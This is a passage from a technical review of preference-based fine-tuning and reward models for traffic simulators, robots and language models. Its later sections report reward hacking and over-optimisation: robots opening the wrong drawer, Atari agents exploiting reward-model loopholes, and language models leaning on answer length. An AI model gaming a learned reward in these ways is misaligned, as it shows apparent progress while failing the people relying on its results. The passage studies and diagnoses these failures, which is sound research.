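$$S(\tau) = \alpha \sum_t \gamma^t \ln\frac{p_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid h_t)}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma\bigl(S(\tau^+) - S(\tau^-)\bigr)$$

Here $a_t$ stands for the moves of all road users at step $t$, $h_t$ for everything before them, and $\tau^+$ and $\tau^-$ for the preferred and rejected rollouts. With $\gamma = 1$, this is the ordinary DPO loss with $\alpha$ in place of $\beta$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the last of 80 moves counts 45% as much as the first.

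Tian and Goel compared this with several alternatives, using Waymo's realism meta-metric and the displacement error of the closest rollout (minADE):

| Training after imitation | Realism | minADE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.721 | 1.398 |
| Pairs ranked by optimal transport (DPA-OMF) | 0.739 | 1.413 |
| Supervised tuning on the 32 best rollouts by optimal transport | 0.723 | 1.428 |
| Pairs ranked by displacement error | 0.714 | 1.379 |
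| Supervised tuning on the 32 best rollouts by displacement error | 0.715 | 1.392 |
| Recording preferred to every rollout | 0.720 | 1.539 |

Supervised tuning on the best rollouts used the same distance as DPA-OMF but hardly helped. It also made the rejected rollouts more probable, perhaps because they come from the same model as the preferred ones and are similar to them. DPA-OMF explicitly lowers the probability of the rejected rollouts.

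Treating every rollout as bad didn't help either. The model already gave the recording a much higher probability than any rollout, and training mostly increased that difference. Afterwards, the model gave the better of two rollouts, as judged by optimal transport, a higher probability only 52% of the time, compared with 84% for DPA-OMF.

DPA-OMF seems to have mainly improved how well the cars follow the map. Among the group scores, map rose from 0.815 to 0.867, while interaction rose only from 0.778 to 0.786 and motion fell from 0.417 to 0.415. The map score has a weight of 35% in the overall score, so its rise is enough to explain the entire gain.

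The choice of features also matters a lot. The total was 0.724 with only the collision feature, but it fell below the starting model's with only progress (0.710) or only comfort (0.705).

The paper's comparison with larger models contains an error. Trajeglish, a model with 35 million parameters, has the same three group scores as DPA-OMF (0.415, 0.786 and 0.867), but its total is given as 0.721 and DPA-OMF's as 0.739. Weights of 20%, 45% and 35% reproduce almost every other total in the table, and they would give Trajeglish 0.740. *RLFTSim* reports a total of 0.7409 for Trajeglish, from group scores of 0.4166, 0.7845 and 0.8703.

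So the total of 0.721 is probably wrong, and DPA-OMF is about level with Trajeglish, not clearly ahead. That would still be a good result for a much smaller model. It is unclear which model the repeated group scores belong to. If they are Trajeglish's, the breakdown of DPA-OMF's gain is unreliable, though its total may still be right.

### Too few rankings make the model worse

Tian and Goel also varied the amount of training data, from an average of 0.5 rankings per scene to 16. With few rankings, the tuned model was less realistic than the model they started with, but realism rose as they added more rankings.

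They then plotted realism against how far the tuned model had drifted from the reference model, measured by KL divergence. With 0.5 rankings per scene, drift only made the model worse. With more rankings, the same amount of drift produced more realism, but realism fell again once the model drifted past some point. More data delayed this over-optimisation but did not prevent it.

Tian and Goel attribute this to a small set of rankings giving an incomplete picture of what makes a rollout good. If the preferred rollouts in a small sample happen to have slower traffic, for instance, the model may learn to drive slowly everywhere. Repetition could also be a factor. If every version trained for the same 200,000 steps, the model saw each pair in the smallest dataset 32 times as often as each pair in the largest. Stopping earlier might then have avoided some of the damage, although the curves suggest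 that 0.5 rankings per scene did harm even at low drift.

0.5 rankings per scene is a lot of human labelling. For 100,000 scenes, that is 50,000 pairs, about as many as in MotionCritic's dataset, and labelling them would take more than 550 hours at 40 seconds each. The generator could still end up worse after training on these labels.

There is no fixed minimum number of labels. Sheng and colleagues improved their animation model with DPO on only 2,216 human preferences, though they had to restrict training to small matrices added to the model. A small dataset may therefore be enough if training can change the model only a little.

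### Is a recording human feedback?

Tian and Goel say that recordings contain implicit human preferences, so their method aligns the model with those preferences without human labelling. This claim has some merit, because the recorded driver chose to wait or go at real risk of crashing, while a labeller risks nothing by picking the wrong video. The driver also knew things about the scene that someone watching a simulation can't see.

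But a recording only shows what one person did, not which of two things that nobody did would have been better. For example, a car might brush a parked van in one rollout and stand in the middle of a clear junction for eight seconds in another, when the real driver did neither. The program can rank these rollouts only because Tian and Goel gave collisions a weight of 10 and speed a weight of 1. Different weights could reverse the order, so the preference comes from the researchers rather than the recording.

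The method also treats one possible outcome as the best one. In the earlier example of two cars at a narrow stretch of road, real drivers in one car's position go first 60% of the time. Suppose that the generator already matches this. Across many such scenes, a rollout in which the driver goes first will be closer to the recording about 60% of the time. With $\gamma = 1$, the loss for pairs of one "go" and one "yield" rollout is lowest when

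$$\frac{p_\theta(\text{go})}{p_\theta(\text{yield})} = \frac{0.6}{0.4}\times\Bigl(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\Bigr)^{1/\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the driver now goes first 69% of the time, and with $\alpha = 0.1$, 99% of the time. The model had already learned the 60% from imitation, and training on the pairs counts the same evidence again. Real training may stop well before this point, but it still pushes the model towards the most common behaviour. The slight rise in minADE, from 1.398 to 1.413, is consistent with less varied rollouts, but it could have other causes, and the paper doesn't report diversity.

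The evaluation can't show whether people would prefer the result. Tian and Goel state that the realism metric also uses the features in their distance, but point out that the distance compares one rollout with the recording, while the metric scores all the rollouts together. This is a fair defence against the charge that they trained on the evaluation metric. Still, if both measures leave out something that viewers notice, the score won't reflect it.

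Their test of the distance itself also checked agreement with Waymo's realism metric rather than with people's judgements. They generated 128 rollouts, sorted them by distance from the recording, and measured the realism of successive groups of 32. Smaller optimal-transport distances went with higher realism, but displacement error stopped being informative once the rollouts were reasonably realistic.

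Tian and Goel acknowledge that the optimal-transport distance doesn't always follow human preference. They could have measured how often it does, because their five participants had ranked 500 pairs of simulations by realism. The appendix reports how long the ranking took, but not how often it agreed with the distance. The agreement rate would be more informative about human preferences than the gain from 0.721 to 0.739.

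### Rankings from rules

If researchers' rules already decide much of the ranking, researchers can also use rules openly. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for a planner that chooses among 8,192 fixed paths. The planner first learns from a mixture of the NAVSIM score and closeness to the human driver's path, then trains on automatically generated preference pairs.

For each pair, the program samples 1,024 paths from the planner and picks the one with the best combined score as the winner. The loser is the path closest to the human driver's among those with a NAVSIM score below 0.3. The planner therefore learns to avoid paths that resemble the human driver's but would cause a crash or leave the road.

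This training raised the NAVSIM score from 88.8 to 90.0. Simply pairing the best path with the worst raised it to 89.3, so the careful choice of losers added 0.7 points. The paper's text gives this figure as 1.2, but that is the gain over no DPO. Because the program ranks the paths by the same kind of score, the gain shows that the planner learned the rules, and Shang and colleagues accept that such rules can't capture every risk. On a separate closed-loop benchmark, the planner completed 30.6% of the routes successfully, against 30.0% for the best competitor listed. The paper reports no result on that benchmark without DPO.

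Azevedo, Achaji and colleagues, in *Improving Consistency in Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Through Preference Optimization*, address a different problem. Many prediction models forecast each vehicle separately, so the most likely path of one car may run through the most likely path of another. Their program combines the paths into several possible futures per scene and ranks each future by

$$C = \text{average final displacement error} + \lambda \times \text{collision cost}$$

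with $\lambda = 1{,}000$, so that futures with collisions always rank last. They train only on scenes with a collision or a large difference between the best and worst future, because otherwise the ranking would be mostly noise. This is a kind of query selection for automatic labels, and it kept about 15% of the training data.

For the prediction model QCNet, the share of futures with a collision fell from 0.86% to 0.63%, while the final error of the best future rose by 1%. For another model, BeTop, collisions fell by 36% and the error rose by 7%. The setting that forces a gap between the scores of higher-ranked and lower-ranked futures was crucial. When Azevedo and colleagues set it to zero, QCNet's collisions more than tripled.

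They also removed the collision cost from the ranking, leaving only the final displacement error. QCNet's collision rate fell by about as much as before, to 0.60%. Recorded vehicles rarely collide, so futures close to the recording rarely contain collisions either. Ranking by displacement error lowered realism in Tian and Goel's experiment, but the two results are compatible because futures can have fewer collisions and still be less realistic overall.

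When Azevedo and colleagues fine-tuned a model directly on the cost $C$ instead of on rankings, the predicted paths collapsed into unrealistic shapes. Ranking is safer because it uses the cost only to compare futures the model already produces, and doesn't reward the model for driving the cost as low as possible.

### Models as judges

Chatbot developers often have one language model judge the output of another. Tian and Goel argue that this doesn't carry over directly to driving because no good open model could take in the data that different driving systems use. Vision-language models can avoid this problem because researchers can turn almost any rollout into a picture or video. *VL-DPO* and *DriveCritic* already use such models as judges.

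How useful these judges are depends on the kind of mistakes they make. Suppose a judge reverses a random 20% of the answers that people would give. If people prefer one rollout 90% of the time, the judge will pick it $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 74\%$ of the time. Its labels still favour the same rollout, but less strongly. If a judge reverses a random share $e$ of answers, roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels are needed. That is 2.8 times as many in this case, which hardly matters because automatic labels are so cheap.

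Consistent mistakes are more serious, because extra labels repeat them. A judge that can't see small gaps in a video will treat near misses as normal, however many pairs it ranks. A judge that favours smooth motion will reward cars that drive smoothly through a junction without yielding. An optimal-transport distance with a missing feature also makes consistent mistakes that extra labels won't correct.

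People can detect such mistakes without labelling the whole dataset. If an automatic judge agrees with human choices about 80% of the time, 400 pairs are enough to measure the agreement with a standard error of two percentage points. Labelling them takes about four and a half hours at 40 seconds per pair. The disagreements are worth examining individually, because several similar ones would suggest a consistent mistake, such as a preference for cars that never yield.

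## Whether the reward model holds outside its training data

A reward model trained on human labels can make consistent mistakes, and it mostly scores rollouts that nobody has watched. Those rollouts can differ from the labelled ones in three ways. They may come from new scenes, such as a junction that appears in no labelled video. They may come from another generator, with faults that the labellers never saw. Or they may come from the generator being optimised, whose behaviour changes in response to the scores.

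### Why held-out accuracy is not enough

Held-out labels usually cover rollouts from the same generator as the training rollouts, so accuracy on them only measures how well the reward model handles new scenes. A few studies have also tested the reward model with another generator. MotionCritic lost little accuracy on the new generator's rollouts, and Cao and colleagues' reward model still reduced failures, though by less than it did with CTG.

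A new scene alone can make a reward model unreliable. *RoboScape-R* (2025) plots the rewards for a successful robot run in an unfamiliar scene. A reward network that hadn't been trained on that scene gave meaningless rewards. A reward based on a world model, which predicts how scenes develop and had learned from far more data, still worked.

Optimisation is a harder test because it makes whatever the reward model overrates more likely. Suppose one rollout in 10,000 contains a car vibrating on the spot, and the reward model wrongly scores it 5 points above all the others. Even if the model gets every comparison with such a rollout wrong, its held-out accuracy falls by only about 0.02 percentage points. But the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective multiplies each rollout's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{R(\tau)/\beta}$. The vibrating car would then appear in 1.5% of rollouts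 with $\beta = 1$ and 69% with $\beta = 0.5$. Real training may stop well short of this solution, but it also makes the vibrating car more common.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, demonstrated the problem on three simulated robot tasks. A program produced 52,326 preference labels by comparing the true rewards of different runs. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels, then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

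| Task | Reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned reward scored the failing robots higher than the successful ones, so poor optimisation does not explain the failures. In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front. If $d$ is the spoon's distance in front of the mouth, the true reward falls as $|d|$ grows, but the reward model had learned something closer to $-d$. The two agree as long as the spoon stays in front. Ten centimetres behind the mouth, $-d$ is higher than at the mouth itself, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

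Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching robot's performance. Validation accuracy predicted such improvements poorly, and sometimes a more accurate reward model led to worse performance.

These are severe cases. The labelled runs came from an expert with varying amounts of added noise, so many of the pairs were probably easy to judge. The robots also apparently trained without a reference model to keep them near familiar behaviour, whereas a pretrained generator would normally have one.

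### Labels from the start of training only

Christiano and colleagues saw a version of this in 2017, when they collected all the labels at the start of training instead of throughout. In *Pong*, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events.

They explain that the situations an agent encounters change as it learns, so early labels capture only part of the true reward. An untrained *Pong* agent probably misses the ball most of the time and rarely scores, so its clips would be much more useful for teaching it not to miss than for teaching it to score. A program supplied the labels in this test, so they contained no human error.

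*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) examined the learned rewards more closely. The agents first imitated an expert on nine Atari games, then trained on up to 6,800 comparisons, 500 of them collected at the start. Most labels again came from a program with access to the game score.

The reward models fitted these labels to very different degrees. Even a perfect model has a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ on every tie, so the share of ties sets a lower limit on the average loss. In games such as *Breakout*, the loss came fairly close to this limit, but in *Enduro* it was more than four times as high. The *Enduro* agent still learned to play well. The game awards points continuously for speed, so the program often labelled one of two almost identical clips as better. The reward model couldn't predict those labels, but it learned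 that crashes are bad. A poor fit to the labels can therefore be harmless.

Human labels caused different errors. In *Pong* and *Breakout*, the labeller cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and making an easy hit after the restart. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the labeller punished deaths, which don't reduce the game score, and the agent became passive.

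People mislabelled 5% to 10% of the pairs. When Ibarz and colleagues simulated errors at that rate, they made little difference in most games but seriously harmed performance in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Points are rare in that game, so few comparisons are informative, which probably makes each mistake more harmful.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz et al., 2018) took the reward model from the most successful run of each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent didn't do significantly better than the original in any game, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. It did much worse in *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, where its predicted reward kept rising while its game score collapsed, because it had found loopholes in the reward model that the labels didn't cover.

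When labelling continued during training, performance sometimes dropped for a while, but Ibarz and colleagues found no lasting exploitation. Once an agent started to use a loophole, clips of it appeared among the comparisons, and the labels corrected the reward. Continued labelling is the best-supported remedy for reward-model errors, since two teams found it helpful with different learning algorithms. It is also practical for games, where 6,800 labels take about nine hours at the 750 labels an hour that Ibarz and colleagues assume. The same number of traffic rankings, at 40 seconds each, would take about 76 hours.

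Cao et al. and the MotionCritic team both appear to have used frozen reward models. Their generators began with competent behaviour and kept an imitation loss, so they were less likely to stray than an Atari agent starting from scratch. But neither team had a way to correct loopholes in the reward model during training. Even one or two extra rounds of labels on rollouts from the partly tuned generators would have helped to find them.

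### Ensembles and shared encoders

Another remedy is to treat disagreement among several reward models as a warning, not just as a way to choose which pairs to label. The reward can then be the average score minus a penalty:

$$R(\tau) = \bar R(\tau) - k\,s(\tau)$$

where $s(\tau)$ is the standard deviation of the models' scores and $k$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose three models score an ordinary turn 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and a strange wobble 6, 1 and −1. Both average 2.0, but with $k = 1$ the turn keeps a reward of 1.9 while the wobble gets −0.9.

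There is little evidence from games and robotics that penalising disagreement between reward models helps. Christiano and colleagues averaged their models' outputs without subtracting a penalty. Ibarz and colleagues used disagreement only to choose clips for labelling, found it no better than random choice, and dropped the ensemble because it slowed training.

The protection is probably only partial, because models trained on samples of the same labels can share a mistake. If the spoon is almost always in front of the mouth in the labelled data, the same will be true in every sample, and all the models may learn the same wrong rule. Their scores would then agree even when the spoon is behind the head.

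A reward model can also reuse the generator's encoder, either its design or its trained weights. Matching the design helped with TrafficGen in Cao and colleagues' tests. Ibarz and colleagues tried sharing weights between the agent and the reward model, and also copying them from one to the other, but both made training unstable.

Sharing weights also risks making the generator and the reward model fail on the same scenes. If their shared encoder represents a car narrowly missing a cyclist in almost the same way as a car touching her, the generator will struggle to avoid the contact and the reward model will struggle to penalise it. A separate encoder might detect the difference. None of these experiments measured whether the two models' failures overlap.

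### Reward models for many robots

Since late 2025, robotics researchers have built reward models meant to work on tasks and robots they were not trained on. The reward model is a vision-language model that takes a video of a robot and the instruction as input and estimates how much of the task the robot completed. Most of the training labels don't come from people comparing videos.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained two such models on 45,072 examples with progress scores from 1 to 5. Some scores came from people who had evaluated robots in RoboArena, a collection of real robot tests. Most of the other videos showed successful demonstrations, which automatically received a 5. A program created failures by cutting some of these videos short and pairing others with instructions the robot had not carried out. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a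 pot becomes a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot.

The test set contains 2,831 examples from 14 types of robot, with instructions that don't appear in the training data. People checked every test label. The larger model's average error was 0.665 points, slightly better than GPT-5 mini's 0.691, but on one two-armed robot it was 1.394. Lee and colleagues also trained the smaller model without some of the artificial failures:

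| Training data | Error on the full test set | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| No shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| No artificial failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

The table supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that artificial failures are necessary for broad generalisation. Outside RoboArena, the test failures came from the same editing procedure as the artificial training failures, so a model trained without those had never seen that kind of example. On RoboArena, where the failures are real, training on artificial ones made almost no difference. But RoboArena was in the training data, so the table doesn't show how well artificial failures prepare a model for real failures on an unfamiliar robot.

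*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on over a million videos from people and 21 types of robot. For successful runs, the model learns to predict the fraction of the video that has elapsed. It also learns from pairs of videos labelled by a program, which ranks a success above a failure, a video that matches the instruction above one that doesn't, and a forward clip above one that partly runs backwards. All clips have eight frames, so the model can't infer the answer from their length.

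The team tested Robometer on 976 runs from three institutions, including three types of robot or hand absent from the training data. They measured how closely predicted progress followed time in successful runs, and how well the scores ranked failed, mediocre and successful runs. For the ranking they used Kendall's $\tau$, which equals 1 when the ranking is perfect.

| Training | Correlation with time | Kendall's $\tau$ |
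|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Progress and artificial comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| The same, plus real failed runs | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| The same, without a pretrained vision-language model | 0.51 | 0.01 |

The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) warns that tests on successful runs can't separate progress from elapsed time. The first three rows support this, since the correlation hardly changed while the ranking improved greatly. These results are better evidence for artificial comparisons than the RoboReward table, because the comparisons helped even on new robots with real failures. The last row suggests that a broadly pretrained encoder matters even more than the comparisons, and the encoder doesn't have to come from the generator.

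Both teams also trained real robots. With RoboReward's larger model as the reward, success rose from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer, compared with 75% and 90% when a person judged each run. On a single-stage task with another robot, success rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer and reached 55% with RoboReward's smaller model. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, but the gains over the starting policies are too large to be chance.

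Lee and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's held-out accuracy and the success of robots trained on it in simulation. They compared an untrained model with versions of it at different stages of training, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict Tien and colleagues. It can be easy to tell a bad reward model from a decent one by its accuracy and still not detect a particular loophole in the decent one.

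### What independent tests found

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, kept the robot videos fixed and reworded the instructions, using 2,390 runs with about nine rewordings each. They counted how often the same run received both a failing score (1 or 2) and a passing score (4 or 5). When the rewording restated an action as a goal, or the reverse, the smaller RoboReward model gave contradictory scores in 9% of runs and the larger one in 11%. For the general-purpose models, the rate ranged from 16% to 61%. RoboReward may have had an advantage because the videos come from its own benchmark.

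General-purpose models also seem easier to exploit. According to *SOLE-R1* (2026), robots trained on scores from models such as GPT-5 mostly failed by finding behaviour that looked like progress without completing the task. Robots trained on SOLE-R1's own reward model more often failed because the rewards were too flat or noisy to learn from.

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative independent test. The study fine-tuned a simulated robot to open the middle of several drawers and used the simulator to record what the robot did. Before fine-tuning, the robot opened the correct drawer in 17.2% of runs and a wrong one in 14.1%. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

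| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator's own measure of completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward, larger model | +5.9 | +11.6 |

Training with Robometer improved the robot's performance, but the robot also opened the wrong drawer more often, which the success rate alone would not have shown. In real-robot tests with 120 trials per reward, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training with Robometer, compared with a rise to 10.0% after training with the simulator's measure.

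Robometer's overall accuracy also looked good, as it scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. For wrong-drawer failures, it did so only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. Overall accuracy was still high because these made up only about 17% of the failures, and Robometer scored successes above the other failures about 91% of the time: $0.17 \times 0.54 + 0.83 \times 0.91 \approx 0.85$.

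Luo and colleagues use the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective to explain which outcomes grow. For an outcome $c$ under weak optimisation,

$$\frac{\partial \ln p(c)}{\partial (1/\beta)} = \mathbb{E}[R \mid c] - \mathbb{E}[R]$$

An outcome therefore becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all the starting model's rollouts. Robometer gave successes an average reward of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, compared with 0.32 for all rollouts. It correctly scored successes slightly higher, but both outcomes were far above the average, so both became more common.

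Combining the two reward models wouldn't have prevented this. RoboReward gave wrong-drawer failures a score of 0.95, compared with an average of 0.79 for all runs, so the mean of the two models' scores would still have favoured those failures. Both models had trained on examples with mismatched instructions, but apparently too few of these showed the robot doing the right thing to the wrong object in the same scene. Luo and colleagues recommend adding more such examples.

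They also turned their explanation into a test that researchers can run before training. They sort a few hundred rollouts of the starting model by outcome, score them, and check whether any kind of failure scores above the rollouts it competes with. In a task where the robot had to stack one of two cubes, the test predicted which of three arrangements would cause problems. In that arrangement, the robot stacked the wrong cube in 20% of runs before training and 69% after. In the other two, this failure disappeared.

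Luo and colleagues also found a fix for training in simulation that needs no labels. After each run, their program returns every object the instruction doesn't mention to its original place, re-renders the images and scores those, so opening the wrong drawer earns no reward. With this change, Robometer raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as the simulator's own measure.

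The repair doesn't carry over directly to traffic, because no instruction names the right car, but the test could. People could sort a few hundred of the starting generator's rollouts by their faults and compare the reward model's scores for each group. If the reward model gives above-average scores to scenes in which nobody moves, fine-tuning will probably produce more of them. The test can't detect faults that first appear during fine-tuning, so researchers would still need fresh labels to find those.

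## What goes wrong when a proxy for realism is optimised

Fine-tuning a traffic generator against a reward model can make the traffic less realistic, even if the model predicts exactly how often viewers prefer any rollout to any other. Realism depends on the generator's whole distribution, in which each behaviour should occur about as often as it does on real roads. A preference reward scores each rollout on its own, so the generator maximises its average reward by producing the top-scoring rollout every time. If viewers slightly prefer drivers who yield, the generator scores highest when its drivers always yield.

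The usual defence is the KL penalty. A short calculation shows how far it holds.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

For a single starting context, the objective for a generator $p$ is

$$J(p) = \sum_\tau p(\tau)\Bigl[R(\tau) - \beta \ln\frac{p(\tau)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau)}\Bigr]$$

Now define a distribution that reweights the reference model by the reward:

$$p^*(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\,e^{R(\tau)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_\tau p_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\,e^{R(\tau)/\beta}$$

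Taking logarithms gives $R(\tau) = \beta \ln\bigl(p^*(\tau)/p_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\bigr) + \beta \ln Z$. Substituting this into the objective leaves

$$J(p) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $p$, and the divergence is zero only when $p = p^*$, so $p^*$ is the best possible generator. For any two rollouts,

$$\frac{p^*(A)}{p^*(B)} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(A)}{p_{\text{ref}}(B)}\; e^{(R(A)-R(B))/\beta}$$

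Under the Bradley–Terry model, $e^{R(A)-R(B)}$ is the odds that a viewer prefers $A$ to $B$. With $\beta = 1$, fine-tuning therefore multiplies the reference model's odds by the viewers' odds. With $\beta = 0.1$, it multiplies them by the tenth power of the viewers' odds, so a mild preference becomes a very strong one.

The optimum matches real traffic only if $R(\tau) = \beta \ln\bigl(p_{\text{real}}(\tau)/p_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\bigr)$ plus a constant. This reward is high for behaviour that the reference generator produces too rarely and low for behaviour that it produces too often. If the generator already matches real traffic, every rollout should get the same reward. A viewer can't give such scores from watching two clips, because the scores depend on how often the generator produces each behaviour.

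One kind of label would work in theory. Take one recorded and one generated continuation of the same scene, and record which is which. The probability that $A$ is the real one is

$$\frac{p_{\text{real}}(A)\,p_{\text{ref}}(B)}{p_{\text{real}}(A)\,p_{\text{ref}}(B) + p_{\text{real}}(B)\,p_{\text{ref}}(A)}$$

and this is exactly the Bradley–Terry formula with the log ratio as the score. A perfect detector of synthetic traffic would therefore be the ideal reward model. Tian and Goel's detector, which relied heavily on smoothness, was a long way from perfect.

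### Two cars on a narrow road

In the example of the two cars that reach a narrow stretch of road together, the reference model's simulated driver yields in 70% of rollouts, goes first in 20% and collides in 10%. Viewers prefer yielding to going first in 70% of comparisons, and going first to colliding in 95%. Among real drivers, 75% yield, 25% go first and practically none collide.

If going first has a score of 0, yielding has a score of $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ and colliding has a score of $-\ln(0.95/0.05) \approx -2.94$. With $\beta = 1$, the weights are $0.7 \times 2.33 = 1.633$ for yielding, $0.2 \times 1 = 0.2$ for going first and $0.1/19 = 0.005$ for colliding. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the probabilities. The table repeats the calculation for other values of $\beta$. Its last column is the KL divergence from real traffic to the generator, so lower values are more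 realistic.

| $\beta$ | Yields | Goes first | Collides | Average reward | Divergence from real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 83% | 15% | 1.8% | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 89% | 11% | 0.3% | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 95% | 5% | below 0.01% | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 0.006% | practically never | 0.85 | 1.87 |

The reward rises in every row, but realism improves and then collapses. At first, the main change is fewer collisions, which is a real improvement. At $\beta = 1$, the generator is still slightly more realistic than the reference model by this measure, although its drivers go first less than half as often as real ones. At $\beta = 0.1$, a driver goes first only about once in 17,000 rollouts. Realism collapses even though the labels contain no errors and the reward model is exact.

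*Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) likewise shows that, for image generators, the optimum shrinks to the single output with the highest reward as $\beta$ approaches zero. Training can also narrow the range of outputs by itself, because a model that shifts slightly towards a high-reward region draws more of its next samples from there. A large $\beta$ prevents this narrowing, but the model then barely improves.

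Much of the damage comes from the question viewers answer. If they could call two rollouts a tie whenever both look like something a real driver might do, yielding and going first would score equally, and fine-tuning would preserve their original ratio of 7 to 2 at any $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the result would be 78% yielding, 22% going first and no collisions, with a divergence of only 0.002. Ties can't correct a ratio that was wrong to begin with, but they stop the reward from distorting it. Allowing ties may not be enough, though, since MotionCritic's annotators rarely used that option.

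### What this does to a safety test

A developer might use the tuned traffic to test a self-driving car that wrongly predicts that other drivers will yield. If the car crashes in 2% of the encounters in which the other driver goes first, its overall crash rate is one in 200 encounters on real roads, about one in 460 in the traffic tuned with $\beta = 1$, and about one in 840,000 with $\beta = 0.1$. The simulator would make a dangerous car look safe, and the reward would not reveal the problem, because viewers do prefer each individual rollout.

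Montali and colleagues argue that simulated drivers following hand-written rules are too accommodating. Preference tuning can produce the same fault in a model that initially generated a realistic mix of drivers. Montali and colleagues also note that minimising collisions is unrealistic but matches human preferences.

The objection is weaker for a planner, which needs one good path rather than the full range of human behaviour. An animator may also not mind if every generated waving motion looks much the same, but a game with fifty people waving would look worse.

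### Over-optimisation

When the measured reward still rises while the quality it stands for falls, researchers speak of over-optimisation. The standard experiment comes from language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao and colleagues, 2022), a fixed "gold" reward model took the place of human judges and labelled the training data. The researchers trained proxy reward models on those labels, optimised language models against the proxies, and tracked both scores. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}})}$ as the distance from the starting model, the gold score follows

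$$G(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on factors such as the size of the proxy model. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. The gold score is back at its starting value when $d = e^{a/b}$, which is $e$ times as far, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty allowed a higher proxy score at a given divergence but produced no measurable gain in the gold score. Stopping at the right divergence therefore mattered more than the penalty.

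Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) reports that the same formula fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as the length of an answer. Penalising length did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Motion generators could come to rely on smoothness in a similar way, since it is easy to learn and often accompanies better behaviour.

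*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of preference labels but didn't identify a scaling law for it. This matters for traffic, where labels are scarce and researchers would like to know how far a given number of labels allows them to optimise the generator.

There is much less evidence from motion and robotics. Tian and Goel's curves of realism against KL divergence are the closest equivalent, but they measure realism with Waymo's metric, not a gold judge. Luo and colleagues' robots opened the wrong drawer more often after training, which shows the effect at two points rather than along a curve. In animation, Tan and colleagues give examples but no measurements. When asked for a person who squats, stands up and then moves forward, one over-tuned model produced a person moving forward while squatting.

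*RLFTSim* (2026) provides a clearer case. It fine-tunes the same traffic model on five rewards, and the table compares the results for three of them with the starting model. The realism scores cover all 44,097 validation scenes, and the other figures cover a fifth of them.

| Reward | Realism | Collisions | Road departures | Mean error | Error of closest rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.7804 | 5.67% | 15.14% | 2.59 m | 1.30 m |
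| Fewer collisions and departures | 0.7786 | 4.51% | 13.95% | 2.62 m | 1.36 m |
| The same, plus closeness to the recording | 0.7803 | 4.93% | 14.73% | 2.39 m | 1.32 m |
| Realism score | 0.7830 | 4.53% | 14.71% | 2.55 m | 1.31 m |

Rewarding fewer collisions and road departures reduced both but lowered realism. The drop was small but significant at the 0.001 level in a scene-by-scene comparison. It came from the map score, which fell from 0.9167 to 0.9117, while the interaction score barely changed.

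Failure rates in the recordings may explain why. The recordings that Cornelisse sampled have a collision rate of 4.2% and a road departure rate of 16.3%. The starting model collides more often than that but leaves the road slightly less often. If the validation scenes are similar to those recordings, reducing collisions would bring the model closer to recorded behaviour, while reducing road departures would move it further away.

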